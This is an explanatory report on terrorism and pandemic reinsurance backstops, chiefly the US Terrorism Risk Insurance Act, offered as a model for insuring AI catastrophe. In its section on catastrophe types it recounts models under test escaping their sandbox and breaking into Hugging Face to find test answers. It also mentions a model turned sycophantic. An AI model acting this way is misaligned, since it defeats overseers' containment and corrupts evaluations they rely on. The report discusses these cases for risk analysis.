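# Government Reinsurance for Terrorism and Pandemics as a Model for Insuring AI Catastrophe

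## What a government insurance backstop is and why one is proposed for AI

A government insurance backstop is a public promise to pay insured losses above the amount that private insurers bear. Most existing backstops cover terrorism. The United States created its program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United Kingdom after IRA bombs in London in the early 1990s, in both cases because private insurers had largely stopped offering terrorism cover. COVID-19 prompted similar proposals for pandemics, but most were not enacted. By 2026 researchers and think tanks were proposing a backstop for AI catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or losses of billions of dollars or more caused by the misuse, failure or uncontrolled action of an advanced AI system.

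The case for any of these programs starts with the price of an ordinary policy.

### How an insurer sets a price

A premium has to cover the expected loss (the probability of a claim times its size), the insurer's expenses, and the cost of capital. Capital is the money an insurer holds beyond what it expects to pay in claims, so it can still pay them in a bad year. The investors who supply it want a return, and for catastrophe risks that return can make up most of the premium.

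A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, or $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, the insurer will see about 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 10 claims, or $10 million. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, which in this case is about $26 million above the average, so the insurer needs $26 million of capital. If investors want an 8% annual return, that capital costs about $200 per policy. With another $2,500 for expenses, the premium comes to roughly $12,700.

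If one shared cause instead hits all 10,000 customers together, still with a 1% chance each year, the expected loss does not change. But in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion of capital, which at 8% costs $79,200 per policy. The premium rises to about $91,700, seven times as much as before.

Even much weaker links make the number of claims harder to predict. With *n* policyholders, a claim probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]). In the example, a correlation of *ρ* = 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to 100. Insurers call losses linked in this way correlated losses, and selling more policies does little to make them more predictable. When losses are independent, four times as many policies only double the standard deviation,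 but with even this slight correlation they nearly quadruple it.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a pricing formula for AI policies with a separate multiplier for shared causes, and they regard that multiplier as the most uncertain number in it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.)

### A $10 billion loss, layer by layer

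Insurers reduce the capital they must hold by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurers in turn buy retrocession, which is insurance for reinsurers. The market's capacity is the total that all these firms and their investors are able and willing to cover. The contracts are arranged in layers, each of which pays for the part of a loss between two amounts, and all the layers together are called a tower.

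Suppose the insurers of those 10,000 companies do face the $10 billion year and have the following tower. The numbers are invented and don't match any country's program.

| Slice of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | Insurers: $1 billion, their deductible |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | Reinsurers: $2 billion, of which they recover $0.5 billion through retrocession |
| $3 billion to $4 billion | Investors in a catastrophe bond, who lose $1 billion of principal |
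| $4 billion to $9 billion | Government: 80%, or $4 billion. Insurers: 20%, or $1 billion, as coinsurance |
| Above $9 billion (the cap) | No layer pays; policyholders go without $1 billion |

The insurers pay $2 billion in total. This is their retention, the part of the loss they must bear themselves. It consists of a deductible, which they pay first, and coinsurance, a percentage of the losses above the deductible. Both give insurers a reason to choose customers carefully and check claims, even when someone else pays most of the loss. The cap limits how much the treasury pays. In this example, policyholders bear the losses above the cap, though a law could require insurers to pay them instead.

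Without the government, the insurers' share of the first $9 billion would be $6 billion. The backstop changes both what an insurer pays and what it has to plan for, because it caps the insurer's losses in the worst year and so lets it calculate a premium.

Actual programs also need rules for when the public layer starts paying. An official has to decide that the event falls under the program, a step called certification. Many programs also have a trigger, a total loss for the year below which the government pays nothing. The government may later recover its money through a recoupment surcharge on policyholders, which would make its $4 billion closer to a loan.

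### Which risks private insurers will take

Private insurers will usually take on a risk if they can estimate its probability, they could survive the largest possible loss, losses are mostly independent, and buyers will pay the resulting price. Whether buyers will pay depends heavily on the other three conditions, as the jump from $12,700 to $91,700 shows.

Terrorism strains the first condition most because attackers pick the time and place and adapt to defenses, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. Losses can also be large. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that September 11 destroyed property worth about $42 billion in 2026 money and cost the US economy some $150 billion once lost output is included. But one attack usually damages only one district, and policyholders elsewhere keep paying premiums.

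Pandemics pose nearly the opposite problem. History gives some idea of how often they occur, but the losses are not independent, because a pandemic shuts businesses in every city during the same months. Insurers selling business interruption cover, which replaces income while a business cannot operate, would owe money to nearly every customer. Trout and colleagues put US losses from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion, which is far more than any pool of private capital holds.

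AI catastrophe is harder to place, because the term takes in events that would look quite different to an insurer.

One risk is misuse, where people use a capable model to cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models), disclosed that Chinese state-backed actors had used its model Claude for espionage against dozens of targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At catastrophic scale, misuse might mean an attack on a power grid or the release of an engineered pathogen. To an insurer, misuse resembles terrorism, except that attackers need less human labor.

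Another risk is the failure of a widely used model, which could happen without an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions. The flaw had reached every user of that model at once. That episode was not a catastrophe, and the best guide to the possible losses is an outage in ordinary software. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty security update, cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars.

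Another possible catastrophe is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a small precursor from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test answers. They moved through Hugging Face's systems for most of four days but touched no customer data, and people regained control.

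All four conditions are hard to meet for AI catastrophes, though how hard depends on the kind of catastrophe. Probability is difficult to estimate because there is no record of catastrophic AI losses, and the technology changes too fast for the record of small ones to stay useful. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. But they also note that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were pricing accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data, which they attribute partly to inspections and engineering staff. Insurers may therefore be able to price AI risk without a long loss history if they can inspect the systems they cover.

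The size of the maximum loss is the harder obstacle to private insurance. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI events below about $50 billion and almost none above. A model failure as costly as the CrowdStrike outage would fall below that threshold, but a pandemic that someone started with AI help would exceed it. No insurance could cover a loss of control that ended in human extinction, which some experts consider possible.

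AI losses are less independent because so many businesses rely on the same few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing underneath. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The risk is somewhat lower because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup helps with an outage but does much less about a wrong answer that nobody notices for months.

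The insurance industry has its own, longer test of nine criteria, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, applied them in October 2025 and found that generative AI failed three outright. According to CSIS, two of these were maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, since a customer knows far more than its insurer about how it uses AI. The CSIS report is inconsistent about the third, naming average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The assessment covered everyday commercial use, and catastrophic AI risk would do worse against the same criteria.

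### AI cover in late 2026

Most insurance against AI losses is unintended. Insurers wrote their general liability, professional and cyber policies before businesses used much AI, and those policies cover AI losses because no clause excludes them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was silent, so insurers had not charged for it.

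Insurers have been closing the gap since 2025, mainly by writing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for US general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists them: one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury; one excludes only personal and advertising injury; and one applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create "content or responses", which covers nearly every current system. Some insurers went further. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough to exclude the claim.

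Insurers have taken up AI exclusions quickly. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the filings by April. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. In July the Verisk executive Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, as Rosanes reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

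Lam defends the exclusions on the grounds that without them underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions will cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Doyle has a stake in the question because Marsh earns its money placing cover, but his worry is fair when AI plays some part in so many ordinary accidents.

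The exclusions so far protect insurers more from lawsuits about AI than from an AI catastrophe. The three standard forms change liability cover, which pays what a policyholder legally owes to others, but not first-party cover, which pays policyholders for their own losses. If a factory burned after an AI-run cyberattack, its owner would claim on the factory's property policy, and the insurer may well owe the money unless that policy has a cyber exclusion.

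Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small US firms that use AI agents. It covers both the firm's own losses and claims by others when, for instance, an agent exceeds its authority or leaks data, according to Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026). Coalition, a cyber insurer, instead added AI wording to existing policies. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) gives the example of a customer suing a technology company because the company's AI product has got worse over time. In September Beazley added cover for firms that voluntarily shut down an AI system, according to Recamara's *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (2026). "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, told Hinton in *AI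 Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026).

Existing AI insurance is small compared with a catastrophic loss. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a $10 billion loss would use up 200 of the largest policies. Even OpenAI reportedly has only up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 3% of that loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

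CSIS and Trout and colleagues both propose a public layer of insurance above what private insurers can cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government would rescue victims and key industries after a disaster anyway, and that by promising the money beforehand it could charge for the promise and require safety measures in return. A backstop might also prevent a repeat of late 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in output if insurers withdrew in the same way, but they rely on models of cyber catastrophe for that figure. They also concede that there is evidence of moral hazard in the US terrorism program, meaning that people with cover take more risks.

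The other difficulty is that a legislature creating an AI backstop now would have to set its deductible and cap without a single large AI loss to go by. Congress acted on terrorism after a loss that had already driven insurers out of the market. With AI, Doyle said in October 2026, there has been "very limited claim activity to date".

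## How the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

Before September 11, 2001, US commercial insurers covered terrorism in their ordinary policies and usually charged nothing extra for it. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the US Treasury office that helps run the program. Reinsurers and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. An insurer that kept covering it would have had to pay for another attack without that reinsurance.

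Terrorism cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, a report for Congress (Webel 2014). Lenders require the cover because the building secures their loan, but it is uncertain how much construction the gap prevented. Webel notes only that some people argue the gap hurt parts of the economy. The findings that open the 2002 Act list harms that could follow, such as stalled building projects and sharply higher rents, but don't measure any.

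Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year program. It has renewed the program four times, most recently through 2027, and bills introduced in 2026 would extend it again. The program works as reinsurance. Insurers pay their customers first, then claim part of the money back from the Treasury.

### The duty to offer cover

The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* contains the Act's current text, with all amendments. When the Act took effect, it voided existing terrorism exclusions in the policies it covers. An insurer could restore an exclusion only if the customer agreed in writing, or got 30 days' notice and did not pay the higher premium.

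Every insurer in the covered lines must take part and must offer terrorism cover that "does not differ materially" from its cover for other losses. If a policy pays up to $50 million for an accidental fire, the insurer must offer the same limit for a fire set by a terrorist. The Treasury's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) exempt price from this requirement, though state law may restrict what an insurer charges. If a customer refuses the offer, the insurer may negotiate a smaller amount of cover. The duty ends on December 31, 2027, even for a policy that runs past that date.

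The covered lines include commercial property, general liability, aviation, marine and workers' compensation. Some cyber policies also qualify. Insurers earned $327.0 billion of premium in these lines in 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The Act leaves out health and life insurance, homeowners' policies, commercial auto and professional liability. A version for AI would have to reconsider the exclusion of professional liability, because those policies carry some of the AI risk that insurers never priced.

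Most customers accept the offer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts the share of policyholders who buy the cover between about 60% and nearly 80%, depending on the measure. About 31% of insurers add terrorism cover to a broader policy at no charge. When insurers do charge, the terrorism cover makes up about 2.6% of the policy's premium.

### What counts as terrorism

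No federal money moves until the Secretary of the Treasury certifies an attack, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary has to find that:

- the event was an act of terrorism;
- it was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure;
- it caused damage in the United States, or to certain US aircraft and ships or a US mission abroad;
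- one or more individuals committed it as part of an effort to coerce the US civilian population, or to influence the US government by coercion.

The Secretary cannot certify an act in a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation claims. The Secretary also cannot certify an act that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty losses. This test measures the size of the event, so it includes losses that fall within a customer's deductible or under a policy exclusion. Only what insurers owe counts toward the later tests for federal payment.

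Because the Act requires a coercive purpose, it excludes accidents and most crimes committed for money. A faulty update to a widely used AI model would therefore fall outside the Act, however large the losses, and so would a theft carried out by an AI.

The Secretary must make the certification decision personally, and no court can review it. The rules set no deadline for starting or finishing a review, but once one begins, the Treasury must announce it within 30 days and then publish regular updates. Certification also replaces state-law claims for injury, death and property damage with a single federal claim, which only the federal district court or courts that a judicial panel designates can hear.

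No Secretary has ever certified an attack, and the program has never made a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260, was not certified. The Act does not require a Secretary to explain such a decision, but the most likely reason is that eligible losses fell short of the $5 million floor. Most of the harm was to spectators, and their hospital bills fell largely on health insurers, whose losses don't count.

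Certifying the bombing would also have brought no federal money, since insured losses were far below the $100 million that the program required at the time. It might even have hurt some local businesses. A customer who declines terrorism cover usually has a policy that excludes certified acts, so certification can take away a claim that the insurer would otherwise pay. The Secretary therefore has little reason to certify a small attack. The lack of certifications so far is weak evidence of what would happen after a large one, and nobody has seen how fast the Treasury would decide or pay.

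### From the trigger to the cap

After certification, the Treasury adds up the year's insured losses from all certified attacks. If the total does not exceed the program trigger of $200 million, insurers bear all of it. Suppose the total is $190 million, and a regional insurer with $50 million of annual premium owes $100 million of it. That insurer gets no federal help. If the total were $210 million and the insurer still owed $100 million, the Treasury would pay it $72 million. Once the total exceeds the trigger, the government also shares losses below $200 million.

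Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the covered lines during the previous calendar year, which is $10 million for the regional insurer. The government then pays 80% of the remaining $90 million, or $72 million, and the insurer pays the other 20% as coinsurance. The deductible applies to a whole corporate group, so a group can't reduce it by placing the loss in a small subsidiary.

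Because each insurer has its own deductible, the federal payment depends on which insurers bear the loss as well as how large it is. Based on 2025 premiums, deductibles across the industry total about $65.4 billion in 2026. If a $30 billion loss fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, each would stay within its deductible and the government would pay nothing. If the same loss fell on insurers with only $50 billion of premiums, their deductibles would total $10 billion. The government would pay 80% of the other $20 billion, or $16 billion, and the insurers would pay the remaining $14 billion of the loss.

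Giving each insurer its own deductible suits an attack on one district, where a few insurers may have most of the exposure. It would help much less after an AI failure that damaged businesses across the country, because the loss would be spread over more insurers, and each would have to meet its deductible before the government paid a share.

Insurers can buy private reinsurance for their deductibles and coinsurance without reducing the federal payment, provided that their total recoveries don't exceed their losses. An insurer that has passed its deductible can ask for an advance before it has paid every claim, but must pass the money on to policyholders within five business days. The Act already appropriates whatever sums the federal share requires, so the Treasury can pay without a new vote in Congress.

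The program applies to at most $100 billion of insured losses in a calendar year. That total includes both the insurers' and the government's payments for all certified attacks in the year. Above the cap, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything. The Treasury sets a percentage by which insurers reduce their payments, so policyholders share the shortfall.

If insured losses reached $150 billion, for example, policyholders would collect about two-thirds of their claims, so a business with a $30 million claim would get roughly $20 million. Any further help would require a new act of Congress. Insurers must tell customers about the cap when they offer, sell and renew a policy.

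### How the government gets its money back

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this reinsurance. After an attack, the Treasury must recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies, and it may choose to recover the rest.

The calculation starts from the insurance marketplace aggregate retention amount (IMARA), the amount of loss that the Act aims to leave with insurers and their customers. For 2026 this is $58,673,180,666, according to the U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025). The Treasury calculated it as 20% of the industry's average annual covered premiums for 2022 through 2024, which was $293.4 billion. The retention therefore rises as premiums grow, without any action by Congress.

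If *R* is the industry retention, *L* the year's total insured losses, and *U* the part that insurers bear through deductibles and coinsurance, then

mandatory amount = min(*R*, *L*) − *U*

and surcharges must raise 140% of that amount. If insurers have already borne more than the retention, the mandatory amount is zero. Any federal spending beyond the mandatory amount is left to the Secretary's discretion.

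In the $30 billion example, the loss is smaller than the retention, so the mandatory amount is $30 billion minus the insurers' $14 billion share. The result is $16 billion, the government's entire share. Surcharges then raise 140% of that amount, or $22.4 billion.

With a $90 billion loss and $25 billion of deductibles, the government pays 80% of the remaining $65 billion, or $52 billion, and insurers pay $38 billion. Because the $58.7 billion retention is now smaller than the loss, the government must recoup the retention minus the insurers' $38 billion, or $20.7 billion. It may choose whether to recoup the other $31.3 billion it spent. For the mandatory part, surcharges must raise $28.9 billion.

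The table adds a $150 billion loss with the same $25 billion of deductibles. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | $30 billion loss | $90 billion loss | $150 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Insurers' 20% coinsurance | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Government's 80% share | 16 | 52 | 60 |
| Policyholders' loss above the cap | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mandatory recoupment amount | 16 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
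| Surcharges at 140% | 22.4 | 28.9 | 26.1 |
| Federal spending left to discretion | 0 | 31.3 | 41.3 |

Mandatory surcharges fall once losses pass the retention, because each extra $1 billion of loss adds $200 million to the insurers' coinsurance and so reduces the mandatory recoupment amount by $200 million. With $25 billion of deductibles, surcharges would peak at about $37.7 billion after a loss of $58.7 billion, and would be almost $9 billion lower after a loss of $90 billion. If the insurers affected by a $100 billion loss had deductibles totaling more than about $48 billion, no recoupment would be mandatory.

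The collection deadline can make the surcharge steep. For any attack since the start of 2024, the Treasury has to collect the whole mandatory surcharge by September 30, 2029. Under its rules, a surcharge normally starts on January 1 of the year after the Treasury announces it. If an attack happened in December 2026 and the Treasury announced a surcharge in 2027, collection might begin in January 2028 and last 21 months. Based on 2025 premiums, raising $22.4 billion over that period would take a surcharge of about 4%, and raising $28.9 billion would take about 5%. If the deadline is close, the Treasury can base the surcharge on estimates of what it will eventually pay.

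A separate limit of 3% of premium a year applies only to the discretionary surcharge. At that rate the Treasury could collect about $9.8 billion a year, so recovering the $31.3 billion in the second example would take a little over three years. Before imposing the discretionary surcharge, the Secretary has to consider the cost to taxpayers, the state of the insurance market and whether small businesses could still afford cover.

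### Who pays for a free promise

Before an attack, taxpayers carry the risk without receiving the premium a private reinsurer would charge. Insurers collected an estimated $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office, excluding captives (insurers that companies set up to cover themselves). Not all of that money is a gain from free reinsurance, because after an attack insurers would owe deductibles and coinsurance, which are now large.

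After an attack of moderate size, the cost moves to commercial policyholders. The surcharge falls on every policy in the covered lines, including policies bought by customers who declined terrorism cover and policies sold by insurers that had no losses. A shop in Nebraska with a $10,000 premium could pay a surcharge of about $400 a year for an attack in Manhattan. The Treasury must consider the effect on cities, rural areas and small businesses when it sets the surcharge. But if it lowers the mandatory surcharge for one group, it has to make up the money through further surcharges.

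After a very large attack, taxpayers may bear much of the loss. In the $90 billion example, they would be left with $23.1 billion if the Secretary did not go beyond the mandatory surcharge. In the $30 billion example, the Treasury would instead collect $6.4 billion more than it had spent. The extra 40% resembles interest, except that it stays the same however long the Treasury waits for its money. It lets the government make money on the losses that the private sector could most easily have financed.

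A surcharge based on total premium also gives businesses little reason to reduce their risk. A warehouse owner and the owner of a prominent tower pay the same percentage unless the Treasury adjusts it, and neither pays less for better security. The Act's conditions for payment cover disclosure, claims handling and accurate records, but not steps to prevent an attack. An AI backstop that charged in advance and required safety measures, as Trout and colleagues propose, would need administrative systems that the terrorism program has never had.

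### Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

Nuclear, biological and chemical attacks could cause the largest losses, and the program covers them least. Insurers must offer terrorism cover only for the kinds of damage they cover when terrorists aren't involved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an insurer that normally excludes nuclear, biological or chemical events, where state law allows it to, need not cover them when terrorists cause them. The Treasury shares only losses that insurers' policies cover, so it pays nothing toward excluded losses.

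Workers' compensation is the major exception. State law requires it to cover terrorism, including nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and doesn't let insurers limit the total they pay. Suppose someone spread radioactive material through an office district. The building owners' property insurers could refuse to pay for decontamination and lost rent if their policies had the usual exclusion. Workers' compensation insurers would have to pay for the medical care and lost wages of every employee exposed at work, and the government would share those costs above each insurer's deductible. Residents and passers-by would rely on health insurance, which the Act doesn't cover.

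Some property and liability insurers accept part of this risk, and the government shares those losses under the Act like any others. Raising the $100 billion cap would make no difference for the other insurers, because their policies don't cover these losses. The same gap in coverage would exist if terrorists used an AI model to make and release a pathogen. Even if the Secretary certified the attack, most of the federal money would probably go toward workers' compensation claims, and many businesses that closed because of the outbreak would have no insured loss for the government to share.

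## How Congress changed the US terrorism program from 2005 to 2026

Congress wrote the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a three-year measure. The act's statement of purpose describes "a temporary Federal program" and a transitional period in which private insurers could rebuild their capacity. The program has now run for 24 years. Congress has never changed the $100 billion cap, but it has changed most of the other numbers, almost always to shift costs from taxpayers to insurers and their customers.

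| | 2002 Act | 2005 renewal | 2007 renewal | 2015 renewal | 2019 renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trigger | None | $50 million in 2006, $100 million in 2007 | $100 million | $100 million, rising to $200 million by 2020 | $200 million |
| Insurer's deductible (% of prior-year premium) | 7% in 2003, 10% in 2004, 15% in 2005 | 17.5% in 2006, 20% in 2007 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 90% in 2006, 85% in 2007 | 85% | 85%, falling to 80% by 2020 | 80% |
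| Surcharges, as % of the mandatory recoupment amount | 100% | 100% | 133% | 140% | 140% |
| Lines covered | Most commercial property and casualty | Five lines dropped | No change | No change | No change |
| Expires at the end of | 2005 | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 | 2027 |

### What each renewal changed

The Bush administration reluctantly supported the first renewal. In June 2005 Treasury Secretary John Snow told Congress that the administration would accept an extension only with a $500 million trigger, larger private shares of losses and fewer lines of insurance. Congress met these conditions in part. It set the trigger at $50 million and then $100 million, and it dropped commercial auto, burglary and theft, surety, professional liability and farm owners' policies, but it kept general liability, which Snow had also wanted to exclude.

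Snow argued for dropping certain lines because one attack would not produce many claims in them. This is a fair description of professional liability after a truck bomb, but it fits an AI failure much less well, since hundreds of accountants or engineers who relied on the same faulty model could be sued at once.

The 2007 renewal widened the definition of terrorism. Until then the Act covered only attacks carried out for a foreign person or interest, so it would have excluded a bombing like the one in Oklahoma City in 1995, in which an American extremist killed 168 people. Removing the condition also spared the Treasury from proving a foreign link before anyone could be paid. The House bill would have gone further by extending the program for 15 years, adding group life insurance and making insurers offer cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The White House objected,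 and Congress settled on the Senate's narrower seven-year version.

The 2015 renewal gradually raised the private share of losses. From 2016 to 2020, the federal share fell by one percentage point a year and the trigger rose by $20 million a year. The industry retention, which sets how much the Treasury must recoup, rose by $2 billion a year from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion, then switched to a formula based on insurers' deductibles. The law also made certification a little easier by requiring the Treasury Secretary only to consult, where previously the Secretary of State and the Attorney General had to agree.

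In 2019, a year before the program was due to end, Congress extended it for seven years as part of a large spending bill. The extension kept the loss-sharing numbers reached under the 2015 schedule and ordered studies, including one on cyberterrorism.

### The same attack under five sets of rules

The table shows the effect of these changes by applying the rules of five different years to the earlier example, a $30 billion attack that falls on insurers with $50 billion of premium in the covered lines. Premiums are held fixed, and all figures are in billions of dollars. Before 2008, the program would have covered the attack only if the attackers had a foreign link.

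| Rules of | Insurers pay | Government pays | Surcharges raise | Net cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6.15 | 23.85 | 3.85 | 20.0 |
| 2005 | 9.75 | 20.25 | 5.25 | 15.0 |
| 2007 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 19.3 | −2.3 |
| 2026 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 22.4 | −6.4 |

The first federal payment falls by about a third over the period. The government's net cost falls much further, from $20 billion to a gain of $6.4 billion, mostly because of the surcharges. The biggest change came with the 2005 renewal, which raised the industry retention from $15 billion to $27.5 billion over two years. The cut in the federal share that Congress phased in after 2015 saves the government only $1 billion in this example.

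Commercial policyholders would pay much of the increase in what Congress calls the private share, through higher charges after an attack. Insurers' own payments also rise, from $6.15 billion to $14 billion, but nearly all of that increase was in place by 2007.

### The lapse of January 2015

Congress once missed the deadline to renew the program. In July 2014 the Senate voted 93–4 to extend it for seven years. The House Financial Services Committee approved a tougher bill that would have raised the trigger for conventional attacks to $500 million, but it never reached a floor vote. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a six-year compromise, which the House passed 417–7 in December.

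Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma then blocked the bill in the last days of the session over a provision unrelated to terrorism. The provision would have created a national licensing body for insurance agents, and Coburn wanted states to be able to opt out of it. The program expired on December 31, 2014.

For the next 12 days, insurers had no duty to offer terrorism cover and could not count on the federal government to share their losses. Many had prepared by adding conditional exclusions, which removed or limited terrorism cover if the program ended. In the new Congress, the House passed the renewal 416–5 on January 7 and the Senate passed it 93–4 the next day. President Obama signed it on January 12. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Dave McCormick, Colleagues Introduce Legislation*, an announcement from Senator Britt's office arguing for early renewal, says cover "effectively became unavailable"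 during the lapse. This is too strong, since policies without a conditional exclusion stayed in force.

### The data call

The 2015 renewal also required the Treasury to collect data from insurers every year. The data include the premiums insurers charge for terrorism cover, where their exposure is, how many customers buy it and how much private reinsurance the insurers hold. Reporting was voluntary in 2016 and became compulsory in 2017. Since the program has never paid a claim, these reports are the Treasury's main evidence on how the program is working.

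The Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers to estimate what they would owe. It needs their figures to work out the federal share because each insurer has its own deductible, though a catastrophe modeler could estimate the total damage without them.

The 2026 scenario combined an attack on data centers in Virginia with an attack on cloud services. Losses from the physical attack would probably fall mainly on the few insurers that cover those buildings, so federal payments would soon begin. The cloud losses could be spread across so many insurers that most stayed within their deductibles.

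The cloud half of the exercise is also the closest the program comes to simulating an AI failure, because customers of one provider would lose service at the same time, wherever they were. The exercise can't show whether the Treasury Secretary would certify the attack or how courts would read the policies.

### The 2026 bills

Congress started early this time. The House passed H.R. 7128 on June 29, 2026 by 373 votes to 15, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*, and the Senate passed its own bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on September 28. Both would extend the program through 2034, but neither had become law by December 5. House leaders had scheduled the Senate bill for December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (2026). The bill goes to the president if the House passes it unchanged,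 but the Senate has to vote again if the House amends it.

The House and Senate bills have to be reconciled because they "differ on key thresholds" (Rosanes, 2026). The version of the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* that Senator Dave McCormick introduced in April changed only dates (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House bill also rewrites certification (Congressional Record, 2026).

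The bill raises the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onward. This would not affect federal payments, because the $200 million program trigger stays the same, though some of the bill's supporters also call the certification minimum a trigger. The change could help some businesses that declined terrorism cover, because fewer small attacks could be certified, and certification can prevent these businesses from claiming under their ordinary policies.

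The House bill also sets deadlines for certifying an attack. The Treasury would have to publish a notice within 30 days of beginning its review and decide within 90 days after that. If it lacked information, it could extend the review until a year after the attack. An attack that the Secretary had not certified by the deadline could never qualify, and a certification would be irrevocable. Mike Flood, the Nebraska Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that markets "tend not to react well to uncertainty".

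A fixed deadline could be a problem when investigators are slow to learn who carried out an attack and why. The FBI did not close its case on the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010. The Act doesn't require the Secretary to name the attacker, but it is hard to establish that an unknown person had a coercive purpose. Attacks carried out through AI agents could raise the same difficulty.

The Secretary could also do nothing, because the deadlines apply only once the Treasury opens a review, and the bill does not require it to open one. The Treasury would have to explain each year why it had not certified an attack, but only for attacks it had formally reviewed. In the debate, Emanuel Cleaver, a Missouri Democrat, worried about "capricious use" of the program and cited reports that a federal disaster worker had used political yard signs to decide who got aid. The bill adds no court review that would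 catch a refusal made in bad faith.

Both texts move the deadlines for collecting surcharges. For an attack in December 2026, the Treasury would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029. If collection began in January 2028, raising the $22.4 billion in the example above would require a surcharge of about 1.8% of premium instead of about 4%. But after an attack in December 2029, collection might not begin until January 2031, leaving nine months to raise the same sum with a surcharge of about 9%.

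The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to add several billion dollars to both spending and revenue and to cut the deficit by more than $1 billion. The deficit would fall even though the government guarantee is free, because of the 140% surcharge.

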